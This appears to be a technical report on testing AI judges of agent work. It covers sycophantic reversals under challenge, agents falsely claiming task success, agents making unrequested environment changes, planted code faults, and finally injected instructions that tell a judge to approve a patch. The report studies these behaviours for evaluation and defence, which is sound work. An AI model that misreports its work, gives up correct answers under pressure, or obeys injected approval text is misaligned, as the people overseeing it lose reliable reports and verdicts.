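Fahad and colleagues give no precision or recall for the neutral request, so it's unclear whether the evidence-first prompt does better than deleting the user's claim. The prompt also changes several things at once, so the improvement may come from the warning or the checklist rather than from the order of evidence and verdict. Some figures are also inconsistent. For feature envy, the rates under the evidence-first prompt imply about 86 samples with the smell, more than twice as many as the dataset contains. The results are reasonable evidence that claims in the request can sway small models' verdicts, but they only weakly show how much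 the evidence-first prompt helps.

### Disagreement after the verdict

A developer whose patch has been rejected may simply tell the judge that its verdict is wrong. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) tested how eight models from 2025 or earlier respond to disagreement, using multiple-choice questions rather than code.

Each model first answered a question and explained its reasoning. The researchers then challenged that answer with a conflicting one from another model. The first answer was correct in about half of the cases, and the other model's answer was correct in the rest. The model saw the conflicting answer either as a user's reply in the same conversation or in a new request that showed both answers side by side and asked which was more accurate.

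| How the model met the other answer | Gave up a correct answer | Corrected a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side, in a fresh request | 31% | 56% |
| Reply with the full reasoning | 45% | 66% |
| Reply: "Are you sure? I think the answer is C" | 43% | 65% |
| Reply: "The answer should be C" | 76% | 93% |
| Formal reply with only the answer | 16% | 32% |

The models adopted an answer that challenged their own in 56.1% of cases when it came from a user and in 43.6% when the two answers appeared side by side, even though the positions and reasoning were the same. The rate fell the most for Llama 3.3 70B, from 86.0% to 56.5%. GPT-4o mini was the only model that adopted the challenging answer more often in the side-by-side comparison (46.1% against 37.6%).

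Three of the replies gave no reasons but had very different effects. The models adopted the suggested answer in 84.5% of cases after "The answer should be C", in 53.8% after "Are you sure? I think the answer is C", and in 24.1% after a formal request to assess the answer C. The first reply can be read as a correction from someone who knows the answer, which may be why it worked so well on both correct and wrong answers.

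**Moving the dispute to a fresh request**, with a side-by-side comparison, led the models to keep 14 more of every 100 originally correct answers than they did in the conversation, but to correct 11 fewer of every 100 wrong ones. When half of the original answers are wrong, final accuracy is about 62% side by side and 61% in conversation. The difference is larger when the judge is usually right. If nine in ten of the disputed answers were correct, accuracy would be about 68% side by side and 56% in conversation.

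Ignoring every objection would do better still in that case, leaving 90% of the answers correct. At the rates Kim and Khashabi found, a side-by-side review improves accuracy only if fewer than about 64% of the disputed answers were already correct. A team can estimate that share for its own judge by having someone check a random sample of the verdicts developers dispute.

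## Testing whether a judge believes an agent's account of its own work

An agent's self-report can also mislead a judge. A false success is a failed run in which the agent claims to have completed the task, as when an airline's agent reports a $686 refund that isn't in the database.

### How common false success is

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, looked for false successes in 9,876 public tau2-bench runs by models from eight families, 1,730 of which had failed according to the benchmark's reward. Advani sorted the failures with a program that searched the agent's last message for fixed phrases. "Successfully", "has been" and "you're all set" were among those that counted as a claim of completion, while phrases such as "I cannot", "unable to process" and "shall I proceed" counted as an honest failure. Messages with both kinds of phrase, or neither, counted as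 ambiguous.

The study also used AppWorld, a benchmark in which coding agents operate simulated personal apps such as email and payments. The agent writes "success" or "fail" to a database at the end of each run, so there is no need to search for phrases to identify its claim. Tests then check what the agent actually did. Advani used 1,879 failed runs by older models such as GPT-4o and excluded agent designs that always report success.

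| Setting | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench, airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| tau2-bench, retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| tau2-bench, telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| AppWorld | 1,879 | 76% | 24% | none |

In the telecom tasks, unlike the others, the simulated customer can also check the state of the system. Advani suggests that this may discourage false claims, but one such domain isn't enough to tell. The share also varies between models, from 13% of tau2-bench failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

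How far a judge should trust a self-report depends on the agent. Across successful and failed runs, the AppWorld agents reported success 2,014 times, and 1,425 of those reports (71%) were false. All 454 of their reports of failure were true. On tau2-bench, only about 7% of claims of success would be false if every successful run ended with such a claim.

One weakness of the tau2-bench labels is that the program checks the wording of the agent's claim but not whether it is true. Suppose an agent cancels a booking against company policy and then truthfully reports the cancellation. The program labels this a false success because the run failed and the message contains a completion phrase. Human labels matched the program's in 91.5% of 200 runs, but the human labelers judged how the agent closed the conversation, so this check may not catch such cases.

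### Five judges and a word-counting classifier

Advani gave five judges from 2024 and 2025 a sample of 295 tau2-bench runs, with roughly equal numbers of successes, false successes and honest failures. Each judge decided whether the agent had completed the task and rated its confidence in that verdict. The next table gives each judge's AUROC for telling false successes from successes, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

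| Judge | Full run | Last message removed | All agent messages removed | Full run and task specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.605 | 0.632 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | 0.545 | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.479 | 0.528 |
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.545 | 0.529 |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | 0.550 | not tested |

No judge scored above 0.65 under any prompt, and asking for a checklist or a turn-by-turn review didn't help much. Adding the task specification raised Claude's score by only 0.056 and GPT-4o's by only 0.041, which is surprising because the specification listed the expected actions.

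A much simpler program did better, with an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen in training. It counts words and pairs of words in the agent's last message, gives more weight to rarer ones, and learns from labelled runs which of them are associated with false success.

But the way Advani selected the runs favours the classifier. False successes had to contain a completion phrase and no failure phrase, while successful runs could end in any way. Some tau2-bench tasks require the agent to refuse a request or transfer the customer to a person, so a successful run may end with "I cannot". The classifier can recognise such a run as a success just because the run lacks the wording required of false successes. The classifier's most important features include "has been", "successfully", "i cannot" and "to a human", which are close to the phrases in the labelling program.

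The same selection probably makes the judges look worse. The basic prompt asks whether the agent completed the user's task and doesn't mention the company's policy, so a judge could reasonably answer no when the agent correctly refused. A fairer comparison would use only successful runs that also end with a claim of completion.

Advani tried to rule out the problem with the wording. Removing the classifier's 30 most important features lowered its AUROC by only 0.001, and a version trained on everything except the last message still reached an AUROC of 0.924. But the first check, and apparently the second, used a random split, so runs on the same task could appear in both training and test data. This lets a classifier learn which tasks agents usually fail.

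### Finding false successes with limited review time

Suppose that people have time to review 10% of the runs. Advani reports that the classifier would find 72% of the false successes and the best judge only 13%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because they come from different mixes of runs. The share of false successes in each mix follows from the published precision, which is the share of flagged runs that are false successes:

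share of false successes = share flagged × precision / share found

This gives 0.10 × 0.50 / 0.72, or about 7%, for the classifier and 0.10 × 0.58 / 0.13, or about 45%, for the judge. When 45% of the runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of the runs can find only 22% of the false successes.

On the classifier's mix, the judge would still find only about 15% of the false successes, based on the error rates implied by the published figures. The classifier's 72% is also too favourable, since it fits the AUROC of 0.94 from the random split much better than the 0.83 on new tasks. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a classifier with an AUROC of 0.83 would find about 46%. That is still about three times as many as the judge, though some of the remaining gap may come from the selection by wording.

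The classifier also needs labelled examples from the domain where a team plans to use it. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, its AUROC was at most about 0.7. Adding 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain raised the AUROC to 0.83 for the simplest version of the classifier, but a more complex version got worse.

### Is the confident ending to blame?

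Advani attributes the judges' poor results to their trust in confident closing messages. If that were the main cause, removing the last message should help a lot, but most of the judges' difficulty remained. Claude's AUROC rose by 0.064, o3-mini went from slightly worse than guessing to slightly better, and the other three judges changed by between −0.02 and +0.03. With about 100 runs in each class, an AUROC near 0.6 has a margin of error of about 0.08 either way, so even the larger changes could be chance.

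The paper supports the explanation mainly by comparing false successes with honest failures. The judges were much more confident that the honest failures had failed, with AUROCs between 0.18 and 0.30, where 0.5 would mean no difference. But both kinds of run failed, so a judge could correctly reject all of them and still get the same AUROC by being more certain about those where the agent admits failure. The comparison therefore shows that judges respond to differences between the two kinds of failure, but it doesn't measure how many failed runs they pass.

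The judges may not have responded to the wording at all. The range from 0.18 to 0.30 covers all five prompts, including the one that removed the last message and the one that removed everything the agent said. The judges must therefore see much of the difference in the tool calls, for example when the agent transfers the customer to a person instead of changing a booking.

The judge results on AppWorld have the same problem. The best judge, given only a list of the agent's calls, had an AUROC of 0.54. But this test also compared false successes with honest failures, and even a perfect judge would have scored about 0.5 because it would not have ranked one group above the other. The result is therefore not evidence that judges miss false successes on AppWorld.

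The best support for Advani's explanation is a small experiment in the paper's appendix. GPT-4o rewrote the last messages of 50 honest failures to confidently claim success, leaving the tool calls unchanged. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judges, each changed its verdict on 11 of the 45 runs that had originally contained an explicit admission of failure (24%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 14% to 39%).

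So the last message can change a verdict, although about three quarters of the verdicts stayed the same. There was no neutral rewrite for comparison, so some of the flips may be ordinary inconsistency. The rewriting also both removed an admission and added a claim, so the test can't show which change mattered. The classifier did poorly here as well. All 50 runs had become false successes, but it changed its answer to false success on only 10.

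An agent's stated reasoning can have a similar effect. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) rewrote only the reasoning in web agents' runs, and judges then passed more of the failed runs.

### A randomised experiment with patches

Li tested the effect of the self-report directly, in a randomised experiment on SWE-bench Verified. It covered 21 agent configurations and 100 issues, which gives 2,100 patches. Each judge assessed every patch three times, in random order:

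- with the patch alone,
- with the patch and the agent's own final message,
- with the patch and a final message that the same agent had written for a different issue.

The unrelated message is a placebo. It shows whether any effect comes from claims about this patch or just from having a message in the prompt.

Li expected the agent's message to make judges pass more failed patches. The table shows the change in acceptance rate, in percentage points.

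| Judge | Failed patches, own message vs. patch alone | 95% interval | Failed patches, own message vs. placebo | Correct patches, own message vs. patch alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −1.5 | −4.2 to +1.0 | −1.2 | −0.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | −0.5 | −2.8 to +1.7 | +0.2 | −0.4 |
| GPT-6 Sol | +0.6 | −1.8 to +3.5 | +0.7 | −0.4 |

None of these changes is statistically distinguishable from zero, and two of the three judges changed slightly in the direction opposite to the prediction. The intervals rule out an average increase in false acceptance of more than about 1 to 3.5 points, depending on the judge. False acceptance could have risen much more than that, since the judges had earlier rejected at least a third of a typical agent's failed patches.

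For Gemini, the change in false acceptance ranged from −20 to +11 points across agents, which was more variation than chance would usually produce (p = 0.03). But each agent had only about 39 failed patches, the other two judges showed no such pattern, and Li ran several tests of this kind. A repeat of the experiment would be needed to show whether some agents' messages affect Gemini's verdicts.

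### Why the two studies might disagree

A judge can read the agent's finished work in a patch, so it needs the agent's description less. In a customer-service run, the judge has to work out the final state of the database from a series of calls and results and then decide whether that state is correct, so a message that states the outcome could have more influence. The judges in Advani's runs may also have missed details that contradicted the agent, because Advani cut each tool result to 300 characters for the classifiers and may have given the judges the same version.

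Li's judges are also newer, but a newer model doesn't guarantee reliable verdicts on the tau-bench customer-service conversations, where results varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 had a Youden index of about 0.47, equivalent to an AUROC of 0.74 for its pass-or-fail verdicts, which is better than any result in Advani's table. The equivalent AUROC was only about 0.62 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, and 0.57 for GPT-6 Sol. Li's test was also easier in one respect, because the failed runs weren't limited to those with a false claim.

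The two experiments also differed in that Li added a message where there had been none, while Advani rewrote an admission of failure as a claim of success. A judge that ignores claims of success but takes admissions of failure seriously would produce both results. That would be sensible, given how reliable the admissions on AppWorld were. Submitting a patch also implies that the agent considers it finished, so telling the judge this in a message adds little.

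All three explanations are plausible, and the published results aren't enough to tell which is right. That would require testing the same judges with Li's three versions of the prompt on runs from both kinds of task. For now, Li's result is the stronger evidence about patches because the experiment is much larger and includes a placebo, but it doesn't show that self-reports are harmless in customer-service runs.

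### Checking the log instead of the message

If a judge doesn't rely on the agent's account, it has to work out what happened from the record. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen et al., 2026) tested how well judges do this for coding agents. The benchmark checks for actions that go beyond the task, such as changing unrelated files or installing unrequested packages. Programs check for most of these, but a judge reads the log to answer four questions. To validate the judges, three people labelled 200 runs, with each label decided by majority vote.

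The table gives each judge's agreement with the human labels, followed by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement.

| Question about the run | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent read the required files and no others? | 96.5% (0.85) | 85.0% (0.08) | 85.0% (−0.01) |
| Did it change its environment unnecessarily? | 92.5% (−0.01) | 98.0% (−0.01) | 74.0% (−0.01) |
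| Did it use excessive resources? | 93.5% (−0.02) | 98.0% (−0.01) | 48.0% (0.01) |
| Did it do what the user asked? | 72.0% (0.37) | 68.5% (−0.12) | 70.5% (−0.03) |

The first three questions concern particular events in the log, and agreement on them is mostly high. All three judges scored below 75% on the last question, which is the closest to an ordinary verdict on whether the agent completed its task. Do and colleagues attribute this to having to follow every action in a long log and work out the combined result. They also found that disagreements were concentrated in runs with exceptionally long logs.

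The kappa values show that the high agreement on the second and third questions means little. Do and colleagues point out that violations of these kinds were rare, so a judge and the humans would agree on most runs by chance. Claude's 98% agreement with a kappa of −0.01 is what we'd see if the humans flagged two of the 200 runs and Claude flagged two different ones. The sample has too few violations to show whether the judges can detect them. Gemini's kappa of 0.85 on file reading is the only one in the table that shows close agreement beyond chance.

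The human labels are also limited, because the annotators were told to judge only what the log shows. Directly checking the database or the code is a better reference for whether a refund exists or the code works.

### A test for one's own judge

A judge can get credit for guessing if it is scored only on how many failed runs it catches. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, took correct runs from a simulated support desk and introduced one fault into each. Four kinds of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the customer's request and this reply still flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the kind of fault. It saw the same input for the correct runs, so it must have flagged those at the same rate. When told to check each step, the same model flagged every fault of these four kinds and none of 100 correct runs. The support desk is scripted, so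 real logs are likely to be harder to judge.

The following test combines Li's randomised design with this comparison against correct runs.

1. Collect runs with known outcomes, including successes, false successes and honest failures. Check the claims against the database or tests instead of relying on phrases, and include successful runs that end with the same kind of claim as the false ones.
2. Prepare a version of each run without the final message, one with the agent's own message and one with a placebo. For patches, the agent's message from another issue works well. In a customer-service run, a message about someone else's booking would look like an error, so a neutral closing such as "Thank you for contacting us" is better.
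3. Look for the same claim earlier in the run. An agent may announce a refund several turns before it says goodbye, and removing only the last message would then leave the claim in place. Remove these statements from all three versions, or treat them as part of the self-report.
4. Judge the versions in random order, with separate requests and some repeats, as in the paired test for code.
5. Compare the false acceptance and false rejection rates between versions, and report false successes separately from honest failures.

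The last step matters because claims and admissions can shift the judge's verdicts in opposite directions. Here is an invented result for a test with equal numbers of false successes and honest failures.

| Version | False successes passed | Honest failures passed | Successful runs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No final message | 30% | 30% | 80% |
| Placebo | 31% | 29% | 80% |
| Agent's own message | 42% | 18% | 86% |

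The judge passes 12 more of every 100 false successes when it reads the agent's claim of success, and 12 fewer of every 100 honest failures when it reads the agent's admission of failure. These changes cancel out, so the overall false acceptance rate is 30% in every version and doesn't show the message's effect. The placebo hardly changes anything, so the content of the message is responsible.

The test needs enough runs of each kind to detect a change in acceptance. If 20% of the verdicts differ between two versions, about 155 false successes give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point rise in acceptance, and about 625 give the same chance of detecting a 5-point rise. These numbers assume each run comes from a different task. With several runs per task, the test needs more runs, and the analysis should resample whole tasks, as Li's did.

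Given a result like the invented one above, a team could hide the final message from the judge, but the judge would then miss the agent's honest admissions too. The team could instead have a program search for admissions and send those runs to a person. Failing those runs automatically would be a mistake on benchmarks like tau2-bench, where refusing the request is sometimes the right outcome.

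## Planting syntax errors and broken links between files

Planting faults changes the work being judged, unlike the tests for comments and self-reports, which keep the work fixed. Because the tester knows the type and location of each fault, they can see which kinds of mistake a judge misses, not just its overall false acceptance rate.

Syntax errors, such as a missing bracket, break the grammar of the programming language. Cross-file dependency faults are visible only to someone who reads two or more files together. For example, a call in one file may no longer match the function's definition in another. Both are the kinds of mistakes programmers make by accident, so malicious code needs a separate test.

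### How to plant a fault

1. **Start from code that passes.** Parse it, run a type checker (a program that checks whether calls and values fit together) and run the tests. Drop any program that fails.
2. **Insert one fault**, and record its type, file and line. If a program has several faults, a judge can reject it for the easiest one and miss the rest.
3. **Confirm the fault with a program.** A parser should reject a missing bracket, a type checker should reject a call with too few arguments, and a test should fail if the fault changes a result. Discard faults that have no effect.
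4. **Keep the clean original as a twin.** If the editing tool reformats the file, run the original through the same tool, so that the two versions differ only in the fault.
5. **Blind the judge.** Don't tell it that anyone has planted faults or how many programs are broken. Remove file names and comments that give the fault away, and judge the twins in separate requests and in random order.
6. **Ask for a verdict, the faulty line and a short description of the fault.** Have the judge quote the line, because models can miscount line numbers.
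7. **Score each type of fault separately.** Report how often the judge identified the planted fault, how often it found the right place, and how often it rejected the clean twins.

Testing planted faults can show that many of them are harmless. In *BuggyMLE*, Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent plant faults in machine-learning repositories, then applied each one alone to the clean code. Of the 364 changes in their first pool, 97 (27%) made no material difference to the program's test score. If a tester counted all 364 as faults, a judge that correctly passed the 97 harmless changes and caught the rest would appear to miss 27% of the faults.

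Each type also needs enough examples, because with only 50 of each, small differences between types mean little.

### Why the wrong fault earns no credit

Suppose a judge rejects 44 of 100 faulty programs and 30 of the 100 versions without the planted fault. If we count only its verdicts, it catches 44% of the faults. But its explanations identify the planted fault in only 20 of the 44 faulty programs it rejects. In the other 24, it objects to something that works.

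The judge missed the planted fault in 80 programs but still rejected 24 of them, with wrong explanations. That is 30%, the same rate at which it rejects clean code, so these rejections shouldn't count as detections. Its real detection rate is therefore 20%. A developer who receives one of the wrong explanations will check working code, find nothing wrong and perhaps merge the patch with the fault still in it.

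Some studies publish only verdicts. If the judge invents faults equally often in clean and faulty code, the detection rate still follows from the two rejection rates:

detection rate = (rejection rate on faulty code − rejection rate on clean code) / (1 − rejection rate on clean code)

In the example, this gives (0.44 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.20. The assumption may be wrong, so the model's explanations are better evidence where they exist. They can matter a lot, because in Jin and Chen's experiment GPT-4o often misdiagnosed the buggy programs that it correctly rejected.

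The scoring needs to allow some leeway in where an error is reported. A parser may report a missing bracket several lines after the gap, and a judge can reasonably report a mismatch between a call and a definition at either place. It also helps to have a person check some of the errors reported in the clean versions, since the original code may contain a real bug nobody knew about.

### Reading past a missing bracket

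This Python function should calculate an average, but a closing bracket is missing:

```python
def mean(values):
    return sum(values / len(values)
```

A parser checks every symbol against the language's grammar, so it reports an unclosed bracket. A language model has no built-in grammar rules. It receives code as tokens, which are chunks of text that can hold part of a word, a whole word or several symbols, and it has learned from large amounts of mostly valid code which tokens tend to occur together.

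Here the name `mean` and the words `sum`, `values` and `len` strongly suggest `sum(values) / len(values)`. The missing bracket hardly changes the code's apparent purpose, so the model may judge the code as if the bracket were there. People miss dropped words in their own writing in much the same way.

A tester can check for silent repair by asking the judge to copy the code exactly before giving its verdict. If the missing bracket reappears in the copy, the judge has repaired the code. It also helps to ask where the bracket is missing, because with a bracket added at the end of the line, the code would parse but then crash when it divided a list by a number.

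A model that does well on syntax tasks may still miss a planted syntax error. In *Exploring Code Analysis*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2023) asked models to write out a program's syntax tree, which shows how its parts fit together. The study has since been extended to 21 models, including GPT-5 mini. The best models scored above 90%. But a model could write the tree of the intended program and still overlook a missing bracket.

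### DeepSeek-Coder on compiler tests

*LLM4VV* (Sollenberger, Patel and colleagues, 2024), an early experiment with planted faults and clean controls, used DeepSeek-Coder 33B to judge test programs for compilers. The programs use OpenACC or OpenMP, two sets of directives, which are instructions that programmers add to code to make it run in parallel. The researchers left half of the files unchanged and damaged each of the others in one of five ways.

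The model first judged the files from the code alone. A second experiment used a different set of files and added the compiler's messages and the program's output to the prompt. The table shows the share of files that the model rejected.

| Change to the file | OpenACC, code only | OpenACC, with output | OpenMP, code only | OpenMP, with output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory allocation removed or directive broken | 15% | 67% | 47% | 47% |
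| Opening bracket removed | 12% | 76% | 74% | 57% |
| Undeclared variable added | 15% | 85% | 64% | 69% |
| File replaced with unrelated code | 80% | 97% | 4% | 65% |
| Last bracketed section removed | 12% | 15% | 33% | 72% |
| None | 12% | 8% | 61% | 7% |

With OpenACC code alone, the judge rejected 12% to 15% of the files with each of four faults. It also rejected 12% of the unchanged files (last row), so it showed almost no sign of noticing those faults.

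The judge rejected 74% of the OpenMP files with missing brackets, but it also rejected 61% of the unchanged OpenMP files, so the formula above gives a detection rate of only about 34%. Only 39 files had missing brackets, so even this could be chance. Across all the OpenMP files, the judge rejected unchanged ones more often than damaged ones, which gives a Youden index of −0.19.

When the model was given compiler and run output, the Youden index rose from 0.13 to 0.58 for OpenACC and was 0.52 for OpenMP. The output probably accounts for much of this improvement, but its effect can't be isolated because Sollenberger and colleagues also changed the files, dropped those written in Fortran, told the model to think step by step, and asked whether each file was a valid test instead of whether the code was correct.

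They also tried a prompt that had the model describe the program before judging it. With this prompt, the model rejected 70% of the damaged OpenACC files, up from 66%, but it also rejected 21% of the unchanged ones, up from 8%.

The judge passed 35 of the 146 OpenACC files with a missing bracket and 12 of the 28 OpenMP ones, even though the output in its prompt was evidence that they had failed to compile or run. The researchers' results for a pipeline that automatically rejects such failures show that all of the files with a missing bracket had failed.

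The faults in the fifth row are different because a compiler often can't find them. The published counts imply that at least 138 of the 176 OpenACC files that had their last bracketed section removed still compiled and ran normally. A test program that has lost its final check may report success. Some removed sections may also have been unimportant, but Sollenberger and colleagues counted every altered file as invalid without confirming that the change did any damage.

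The unchanged OpenACC files had a similar problem. The counts imply that the judge passed 115 of the 891 even though those 115 had failed to compile or run in the researchers' setup, and the scoring treated these verdicts as correct. Starting only from code that compiled and ran would have avoided this.

DeepSeek-Coder 33B is now several generations old, so its error rates are weak evidence about current judges. The results are more useful as a warning about how to read such tables, because a 74% detection rate can mean very little when the judge also rejects most clean files.

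### A broken caller in an unchanged file

A patch can be correct in the file it changes and still break another file. Suppose a shop's code has a function that applies a discount, and a patch adds shipping to that function.

```python
# pricing.py, before the patch
def final_price(price, percent_off):
    return price * (1 - percent_off / 100)

# pricing.py, after the patch
def final_price(price, percent_off, shipping):
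    return price * (1 - percent_off / 100) + shipping

# checkout.py, which the patch does not change
total = final_price(80, 25)
```

Before the patch, the call in `checkout.py` returned 60. After the patch, it crashes because the function now needs a third argument. A judge that sees only the diff, the lines the patch changes, cannot tell that this call breaks. It may reasonably warn that other callers could break, but that warning would fit any change of this kind.

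A tester can turn this into a planted fault by taking a complete patch that changes both files and undoing the change to `checkout.py`. The complete patch is the clean twin. If the judge sees only the change to `pricing.py`, its input is the same for both versions, so apart from random variation it rejects both equally often and its Youden index is zero, however good the model is.

Giving credit for the right explanation also has limits. A judge that always warns about outdated callers will earn that credit whenever an outdated caller is the planted fault, but it will give the same warning about the clean version.

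A type checker can catch the missing argument. It wouldn't catch a patch that keeps two arguments but changes the second from a percentage to a fraction:

```python
# pricing.py, after a different patch
def final_price(price, fraction_off):
    return price * (1 - fraction_off)
```

The call `final_price(80, 25)` still runs but now returns −1,920. Finding this fault requires a test that covers the checkout or a reader who compares both files. A useful set of cross-file faults should include both kinds, with separate scores for each.

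### Missing context or failed reasoning

A judge may miss a cross-file fault because it didn't have the relevant file, or because it had the file and failed to make the connection. Showing the same judge three views of each pair of twins helps separate these causes. Here is an invented result.

| What the judge sees | Faulty versions rejected | Clean twins rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The change to `pricing.py` | 20% | 20% |
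| The change and both complete files | 85% | 10% |
| The whole repository | 60% | 10% |

In the first row, the judge lacks the information it needs, so its rejections are guesses. In the second, it has all the information it needs but still passes 15% of the faulty versions, so those misses are reasoning errors. With the whole repository, it passes another 25% because it doesn't find `checkout.py` or doesn't notice the relevant line.

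If the judge explores the repository with tools, its log shows which of these happened. A judge that never opened `checkout.py` needs better search, such as a tool that lists every call to a changed function. If it opened the file and still passed the patch, better search won't help.

For the second view, the tester can use the record made when planting the fault to choose the right files. This makes the judge's task easier than in practice, because the selection shows the judge where to look. The tester needs to select exactly the same files for the clean twins.

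### Faults in a single file from a repository

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RepoDebug*, planted 22 types of fault in files from 63 GitHub repositories in eight programming languages. They used a parser to find suitable places and changed the code automatically, for example by removing a bracket or replacing a function's name with another. The test set has 5,438 faulty versions of files from 17 of the repositories.

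*RepoDebug* measures debugging rather than judging. Each model received one faulty file at a time with a list of possible fault types, and had to identify the type, give the line number and write a correction. The prompt allowed models to answer that there was no error, but the test set contains no clean files, so the results do not measure how often the models would reject working code.

The table shows how often three of the ten models identified the type of fault and how often they found its line.

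| Planted fault | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, type | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, line | DeepSeek-R1, type | DeepSeek-R1, line | GPT-4o, type | GPT-4o, line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 54% | 11% | 60% | 6% | 39% | 5% |
| Reference (a wrong name or parameter) | 40% | 12% | 33% | 5% | 30% | 7% |
| Logic | 51% | 7% | 52% | 3% | 25% | 1% |
| Two to four faults | 4% | 25% | 1% | 11% | 2% | 16% |

For files with several faults, giving the right number of faults counted as identifying the type, and finding at least one faulty line counted as finding the fault. Claude found at least one faulty line in 25% of these files but found every faulty line in only 0.1%.

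Even for syntax errors, models identified the type of fault much more often than its line. Claude's score on them would fall from 54% to at most 11% if it got credit only for naming the right fault on the right line. But part of the difficulty may have been counting lines. In one published example, GPT-4o reported a fault on line 270 as being on line 485. Liu and colleagues also note that models sometimes wrote a correct fix but gave the wrong line.

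The line scores favor models that list many lines, because an answer counts as correct if it includes the faulty line, with no penalty for extra ones. Liu and colleagues observed that models tended to report more errors than the file contained. A judge that did this would reject a lot of working code.

Some of the reference errors involve more than one file, such as a Java file that imports the wrong class from another part of the project. Liu and colleagues group these with other reference errors, including a wrong variable in a return statement, so Claude's 40% doesn't measure cross-file faults alone. The models saw only the file with the fault. In the Java example, that file contains a clue, because it now imports two classes with the same name from different places. Other cross-file faults may leave no such clue.

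Liu and colleagues ran all the faulty code and report that it compiled without immediate failure for only about 5% of the planted faults. In one of these cases, a method that should return whether a catalogue is visible instead returns a different value with a similar name and the same type. The program runs, but later steps use the wrong value.

A compiler and a first run would therefore catch about 95% of these faults without a language model. If the share is the same in the test set, only about 270 of the 5,438 faults would get past both. A team that already compiles its code should score its judge separately on the kind of faults that get past both, since a high average over the whole set could come almost entirely from errors the judge would never need to find.

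### Following dependencies between parts of a program

To notice a broken caller, a judge has to work out which parts of a program depend on each other. Ma and colleagues tested related skills by asking models to list which functions call which others and to trace how values pass between variables. These tasks test code analysis rather than judging, because the models didn't have to decide whether the program worked.

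The models did worse on these tasks than on syntax. The best ones showed what Ma and colleagues call initial competence, scoring three to five times as high as mid-tier models. When the models traced how values pass through a program, their results also depended heavily on the project, with F1 scores ranging from 0 to 1.

That range runs from complete failure to a perfect result, so a judge that follows dependencies well in one repository may fail in another. A team can learn more about a judge's reliability by planting faults in the team's own code than from an average on a public benchmark.

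Errors can also be harder to find in longer inputs. In *RepoDebug*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found a faulty line in 20.7% of inputs with fewer than 500 tokens but in 13.5% of those with 500 to 1,000. Whole repositories are far longer, although a judge with search tools doesn't have to read everything at once.

### Repairing whole machine-learning repositories

*BuggyMLE* gives newer models the whole repository and lets them run the code. Wu and colleagues built working programs for 22 data-science competitions and planted faults in data loading, training, evaluation and other steps. They kept a fault only if the program crashed or its score fell by more than the normal variation between runs. One cross-file fault, which no compiler would report, changes a shared constant and so silently alters a threshold in another module.

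This also tests debugging, since the agent has to repair a repository that always contains faults. The next table shows how many of the 22 repositories three of the models each fully repaired. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | 1 fault | 5 faults | 10 faults | 23 to 60 faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 20 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
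| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 17 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Part of the decline comes from the scoring, because a full repair requires fixing every fault. An agent with an independent 82% chance of fixing each of ten faults would fully repair about 14% of the repositories, which is Opus's result. This is another reason to plant one fault at a time when testing which types of fault a judge misses.

A program's score can recover while faults remain. On the repositories with ten faults, Opus restored an average of 92% of the clean program's score but fully repaired only three. In a larger experiment on 190 synthetic repositories with ten changed blocks of code each, 69% of Claude Opus 5's runs restored the clean score, but only 53% also fixed the confirmed faults. The score and the faults therefore need separate checks, as do a judge's verdict and its explanation.

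An LLM judge made those decisions about the faults, but its task was easier than reviewing unknown code. In the main benchmark, the judge received the exact change that introduced each fault and an explanation of the damage, then decided whether the agent had fixed the fault or only hidden its symptom. In the larger experiment, the judge reviewed the whole repository in a single pass, again with a report of the confirmed faults. A judge that does well with this information may still miss the same faults without it.

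*BuggyMLE* also includes a blind human review of how realistic its planted faults are. Claude Opus 5 had rated the faults' realism on a scale from 1 to 5, and a machine-learning practitioner then rated 30 of the 222 faults without seeing those ratings. The practitioner considered 27 plausible in real projects and agreed with the model's broad rating also for 27 (95% confidence interval about 74% to 97%). This supports the realism ratings, but the review did not test how accurately the other judge recognises a successful repair.

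Realism matters because obvious faults can make a reviewer look better than it is. Claude Sonnet 5 completely removed 16% of the faults rated 4 or 5 for realism, compared with 27% to 28% of the less realistic ones. All ten models examined fault by fault did worst on the most realistic faults.

Faults were also harder to fix when they didn't affect the score the agent could see. In one case, shifting the labels by one position left the validation score at 0.953 but reduced the score on hidden test data to 0.017. A judge that can run code may also miss such faults if it checks only the printed result.

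Many of the planted faults came with a comment justifying the change, which makes it harder to tell why a model missed them. Testing each fault with and without its comment would show whether the model missed the fault because of the comment or would have missed it anyway.

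## Testing whether a judge notices injected payloads

An injected payload is content that someone inserts into the material under review. It can be malicious code, such as a backdoor, or text addressed to the judge, such as an instruction to approve the patch. A judge may resist such instructions but miss malicious code, or the reverse, so the two abilities need separate tests.

| | Detection test | Task-keeping test |
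|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the judge report malicious code? | Does the judge keep to its task when the material contains text addressed to it? |
| Success | It flags the change and identifies the malicious part | It gives the same verdict as without the text, and may also report the text |
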